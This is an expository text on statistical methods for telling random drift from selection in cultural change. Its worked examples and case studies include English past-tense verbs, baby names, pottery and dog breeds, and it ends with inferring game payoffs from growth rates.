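Under drift, every Y has an average of zero and a variance of 1/N. We don't know N, but it is the same for every Y, so the scatter of the Y values estimates it. The question is then whether some numbers with an unknown variance have an average of zero, which is what a t-test answers. With L changes, whose average is Ȳ and whose standard deviation is S,

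t = Ȳ / (S/√L)

and we compare t with Student's distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom.

The table applies the formula to two invented records of a word form over 50 years. Both start at 20% and end at 60%.

| Year | Steady record | Y | Jagged record | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | 20% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 0.034 | 40% | 0.112 |
| 20 | 30% | 0.020 | 25% | −0.068 |
| 30 | 41% | 0.054 | 50% | 0.129 |
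| 40 | 48% | 0.032 | 38% | −0.054 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.054 | 60% | 0.101 |

In the steady record, Ȳ is 0.039 and S is 0.015, so t is 5.9 and p is 0.004. In the jagged record, Ȳ is 0.044 but S is 0.097, so t is 1.0 and p is 0.37. The test rejects drift only for the steady record, although the form gained 40 points in both.

If a generation lasts one year, the scatter implies a population of about 4,700 in the steady record and about 107 in the jagged one. Over 50 years, drift would typically change a 20% share by about 6 percentage points in the larger population and about 31 in the smaller. Assuming a different generation length wouldn't change the conclusion, because it would multiply every Y by the same factor.

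The test needs at least three time points because it judges the strength of drift from the scatter among changes, and two points give only one change. The first and last points alone are enough to estimate the advantage, which is ln(6)/50, or 3.6% a year, in both records.

Earlier researchers had instead compared the best-fitting model with selection to the best-fitting model without it, using a standard reference distribution that is accurate only for long time series. Feder and colleagues found that with few time points this method rejects drift too often, in some settings 50 times as often as it should. In their simulations, the increment test's false-positive rate stayed close to the stated rate.

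### When selection goes unnoticed

The increment test misses very weak selection, because drift dominates the changes in frequency, and very strong selection, because the favoured variant takes over between two samples and later samples add no information. Feder and colleagues estimate that a record starting at an even split is best suited to detecting an advantage of about 2.9% per generation if it covers 100 generations, and about 0.29% if it covers 1,000.

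Small samples reduce the test's power further. Feder and colleagues applied it to viruses that had adapted to heat in a laboratory, with at most ten viruses sampled at each time point. The result was significant for only one mutation, although most of the mutations were probably beneficial. In yeast, with samples of up to 150, the test detected selection on two of three probably beneficial mutations, but only after Feder and colleagues had shortened each record to a suitable stretch.

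### English verbs

Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, used the test on three kinds of change in English. The largest set came from more than 400 million words of American texts from 1810 to 2009. It included 704,081 uses of 36 verbs that had two competing past-tense forms, such as "lighted" and "lit", each occurring at least 50 times.

Each verb's uses were then divided into periods with roughly equal numbers of uses. The number of periods was the natural logarithm of the verb's total uses, rounded up. "Light" occurs 8,869 times in the past tense, so it has ten periods, the first covering 1810 to 1863 and the last 1994 to 2009.

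| Change in English | Records tested | Drift rejected at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular or irregular past tense | 36 | 6 |
| Use of "do" in questions and negatives ("Say you?" to "Do you say?") | 4 | 2 |
| Position of the negative ("Ic ne secge" to "I say not") | 2 | 2 |

Of the six verbs, "lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove" gained on the regular forms, while "weaved" and "smelled" gained on the irregular ones. In 36 tests, drift alone would produce 1.8 results below 0.05 on average, so about 30% of the six are probably false positives. The evidence that selection acts on some of the verbs is stronger than the evidence for any one of them, because the 36 p-values as a group are lower than drift would produce (p = 0.002).

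Newberry and colleagues suggest that irregular forms gain when similar-sounding irregular verbs become common. "Dove" spread while cars made "drove" more common, and "quit" replaced "quitted" as "split" became more common. This is a plausible source of selection, though the test does not address causes.

Tests rejected drift for "do" in negative statements and negative commands but not in questions. The proposed explanation is that "do" became common in questions by chance and that speakers then preferred it elsewhere for consistency. The first part is much weaker than the second, because a test with limited power often gives a p-value of 0.18 or 0.27 even when selection is present.

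The verb form "knit" has an estimated N × s of 1.67, so selection may well favor it, but too weakly to be distinguished from drift. If we treat N as the size of a Moran population, a form with that advantage would win about 70% of the time when it starts at half the population. "Lit", with an N × s of 30.5, would lose about once in four million times from the same start.

### Do rare words drift more?

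For the 20 verbs with the least evidence of selection, Newberry and colleagues estimated the population size N, assuming the selection coefficient s was zero. More common verbs had larger estimates, with a correlation of 0.66 between log frequency and log N. A person who hears a verb every day gets a more accurate sample of how others use it than a person who hears it once a year, so common verbs should drift less. This could explain why rare irregular verbs change faster, even if selection on common verbs is no stronger.

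However, part of the correlation may come from the texts and not from speech. In *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) note that a finite collection of texts adds its own fluctuations, which the analysis counts as drift. By a rough calculation, this counting noise alone would give an apparent N equal to the number of uses per period times the length of a period in years. For "spoil", which has 1,045 uses in seven periods, that is about 4,300, and the estimate was 3,431, so most of its apparent drift could be counting noise. For "knit", it is about 2,800, but the estimate was only 333, so most of its fluctuations are real. Since counting noise is greater for rarer verbs, some correlation would appear even if all verbs drifted equally in speech.

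In these records, N is an effective population size. According to Guerrero Montero and colleagues, it also reflects how often people use a verb and how long they remember what they heard.

### The verdict depends on the grouping

Grouping the years smooths the record, which makes it look more like selection. Averaging neighbouring pairs of points in the jagged record above gives 30%, 37.5% and 49%, a steady rise. The p-value falls from 0.37 to 0.12, although we have discarded half of the time points. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016), the preprint of the verb study, showed that grouping can turn a simulated neutral record into the S-shaped curve that linguists often treat as a sign of selection.

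Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the verb analysis with 13 ways of grouping the years. Most groupings gave between three and seven significant verbs, consistent with the original six, but the verbs differed between groupings. "Sneak" was significant in almost all the groupings with equal numbers of uses and in none with periods of fixed length. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" were significant in most groupings. Between 9 and 11 verbs never came close to significance.

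The verb "burn" shows how the choice of periods can hide a change. When each period contains an equal number of uses, the first period is long, and "burned" already accounts for 86% of the uses in it. With ten-year periods, "burned" rises from 36% to 62% to 82% over the first three decades, which looks like strong selection.

In other cases the test responds to changes unrelated to competition. "Telled" occurs only four times after the first three periods, always in fiction, apparently to mark a type of character. The test can't handle shares of exactly zero, so the analysis added one use of "telled" to each period without any. Its share then fluctuated only because the number of uses of "told" changed, and this gave a p-value of 0.12. Holding the share constant after the third period raises the p-value to 0.21.

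Karjus and colleagues also built records on which the test is unreliable. If speakers first favour one form and later the other, the gains and losses cancel and the result indicates drift. If the texts cover only the beginning or end of a change, there may be too little of it to detect. Even for a clean S-curve, the rescaled changes often don't follow the normal distribution that the t-test assumes.

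Their simulations followed a population of 1,000 for 200 generations. Without selection, the test wrongly rejected drift about 5% of the time when the record was ungrouped, as it should, and more often when it was grouped. When a variant started at a frequency of 5% and had an advantage of 4% per generation, the test worked well under nearly any grouping. With the record grouped into ten periods, the test failed to detect selection in more than 10% of cases at an advantage of 7%, and in more than 90% at an advantage of 10%.

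The critics do not dispute that drift can explain most of the 36 records. Newberry and colleagues had already reported the 30% false-alarm rate, and they aimed to describe the verbs as a group. The criticism matters to anyone who wants to know whether a particular word changed because speakers preferred it.

Guerrero Montero and colleagues, who include three of the four critics, then tried a better method, which replaces the bell curve with a distribution that stays between 0% and 100% and allows for forms that have died out or taken over. They simulated 1,000 neutral records for each verb to obtain a p-value. They compared this method with the increment test on the 36 verbs, using periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, for a total of 108 analyses. In 30 of these analyses, the data failed the increment test's own check for bell-shaped changes.

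The better method still gave different results for different groupings, so they concluded that some changes are inherently hard to classify. When they took all three groupings into account, they classified ten verbs as probably under selection. These include "light", "wake" and "smell" from the original six, and "burn" and "spill", whose changes Newberry and colleagues had said drift could explain. "Light", "wake" and "smell" therefore have the best support for selection, though all three analyses used the same texts.

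### Looking for the cause

An estimate of s combines all the reasons speakers favour a form. To separate two of these reasons, Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared 19 verbs whose regular past tense would repeat a consonant, as in "betted", with 34 other verbs. In the 19 verbs, ease of pronunciation favours the irregular form, while a simpler grammar favours the regular one. The study found that ease of pronunciation tended to prevail.

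The method was also tested on the Spanish spelling reforms of the 18th and 19th centuries, where the cause of the change is known. Without using their dates, it located the reforms accurately from the changing shares of competing spellings. This is better evidence that the method works than agreement between statistical methods, but an official reform is a far stronger force than most preferences.

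### Names, pots and random copying

Another approach looks at how many variants are common and how many are rare, without tracking how their frequencies change over time. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, examined first names, archaeological pottery and the technologies in patent applications. In all three, variant frequencies followed a power law, with a few variants very common and a great many rare. A model of random copying with occasional invention of new variants reproduces this pattern, and Bentley and colleagues concluded that such choices are often neutral with respect to value. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that the same model explained the popularity of breeds in the United States over 50 years, apart from large shifts in a few of them.

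*Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how the archaeologist Neiman, in the 1990s, compared the diversity of pottery decoration in southern Illinois with the diversity expected under drift in a sample of the same size. The comparison suggests drift if the two match and selection if they don't.

A distribution that matches the one expected under drift does not rule out selection, because several ways of copying can produce nearly the same distribution. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* calls this problem equifinality and examines which ways of copying can be told apart using such data. Guerrero Montero and colleagues note that the distributions of baby names and of Hittite bowl types were both consistent with drift at a single point in time. Closer study, for example of how quickly the most popular types are replaced, showed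 that neither was neutral.

Norwegian names are a useful comparison because children inherit surnames but parents choose first names. *You Name It* plots the first names Alf, Alfred and Arnold beside the surnames Brekke, Moe and Haugen. The surnames fluctuate much as drift predicts, while the first names follow largely smooth curves. Counts of each name at a single time would not show this difference.

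Pottery records have a problem similar to the grouping of years. *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data* stresses that an excavated layer contains pots that accumulated over a whole phase, so its shares are averages over time from a sample of unknown completeness. Even a long record does not show which process produced it if we look only at its overall shape. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) repeats, for new words, the argument that several processes of spread produce the same S-curve.

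### How growth depends on frequency

Newberry and Plotkin (2022), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, compared how fast variants grow when they are rare and when they are common. They sorted variants into frequency classes and estimated one growth rate for each class, choosing the rates so that the expected number of copies in the next year matched the observed number.

Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 babies have names from the most common class this year, and 9,600 of 100,000 do next year. The number of babies with other names then rises from 90,000 to 90,400. The common names have grown by a factor of 0.96 and the others by 1.0044, so the common names are at a disadvantage of about 4.5% a year. The data determine only this relative difference, because multiplying the fitness of every class by the same number does not change the expected name frequencies.

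The preprint *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021) reports that the most common first names decline by 2% to 6% a year, while names given to about one baby in 10,000 grow by 1% to 3%. The pattern held in the United States, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Biblical names had an advantage in every frequency class. These results count against neutral copying for first names, since growth would not depend on frequency under drift.

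Synonyms may behave in the opposite way to names. *Dominant words rise to the top by positive frequency-dependent selection* (2019) argues that words such as "sofa" and "couch" do better the more common they are, but accepts that drift alone could also let one word replace the rest. In the terms of the first section, the names resemble a Snowdrift game and the words a Stag Hunt.

The resemblance is loose, however, because an estimated growth rate is an average over all the variants in a class, whatever the reason for their growth. Among dog breeds, the estimates fitted a model in which owners prefer novelty, so that each year's new breeds outgrow the previous year's by about 1% a year. Owners in this model don't respond to how common a breed is. Common breeds grow more slowly because they tend to be older, having had more time to spread.

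### Newer methods

Recent genetic methods can estimate frequency-dependent selection from shorter and noisier records. *Bayesian inference from time series of allele frequency data using exact simulation* (2025) estimates a gene variant's age and the selection on it under almost any form of frequency dependence, treating the observed frequencies as noisy samples. *Signature-Informed Selection Detection* (2025) compares simulated records with the real one instead of calculating the real record's probability. It can simulate selection that favours rare variants, and it has been applied to yeast and fruit flies. *Fitness inference tested by in silico population genetics* (2025) tests two methods of estimating fitness on simulated populations, where the true fitness is known, as it never is for historical records.

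*Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps* (2026) fits a replicator equation with selection strength β, plus the random sampling of the bag-of-balls model, to dialect surveys. A map gives many local histories instead of one, although neighbouring places influence one another. The study also shows that the routine practice of leaving out rare variants affects the estimates. If the remaining variants make up 80% of all uses, the variance due to drift appears 25% larger and, under one way of setting up the model, β appears 20% smaller.

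### From growth rates to payoffs

Suppose we had a perfect record of two strategies in a large population and knew that payoffs caused all the selection. When selection is weak, the logarithm of the ratio of A to B users changes at a rate proportional to

β × [(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)]

The record therefore gives A's growth rate when it is rare, which is proportional to β(b − d), and when it is common, which is proportional to β(a − c). If A gains 2% a year when rare and loses 4% a year when nearly everyone uses it, the interior equilibrium x* is 2/(2 + 4), or one third. β cancels in this ratio, so a good record can locate x* and show which of the four kinds of game the population is playing.

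A record of one strategy replacing another cannot show whether the change did people any good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section (a = 2, b = −1, c = 3, d = 0), everyone's payoff falls from 2 to 0 when B takes over. In a game with a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2, it rises from 0 to 2. The two games would leave the same record because a − c and b − d are −1 in both.

To infer payoffs from growth rates, a researcher would also need to measure what users of each strategy earned, both when A was rare and when it was common. Records of who copied whom would help to show that people responded to those earnings and not to novelty or prestige. An outside event that changed the payoffs, such as a new tax on one of two crops, would serve the same purpose as the label swap in an experiment. Baby names have no earnings to measure, so even a much longer register could not supply payoffs. Records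 of farms that switched between crops might supply them if the owners also wrote down their harvests.
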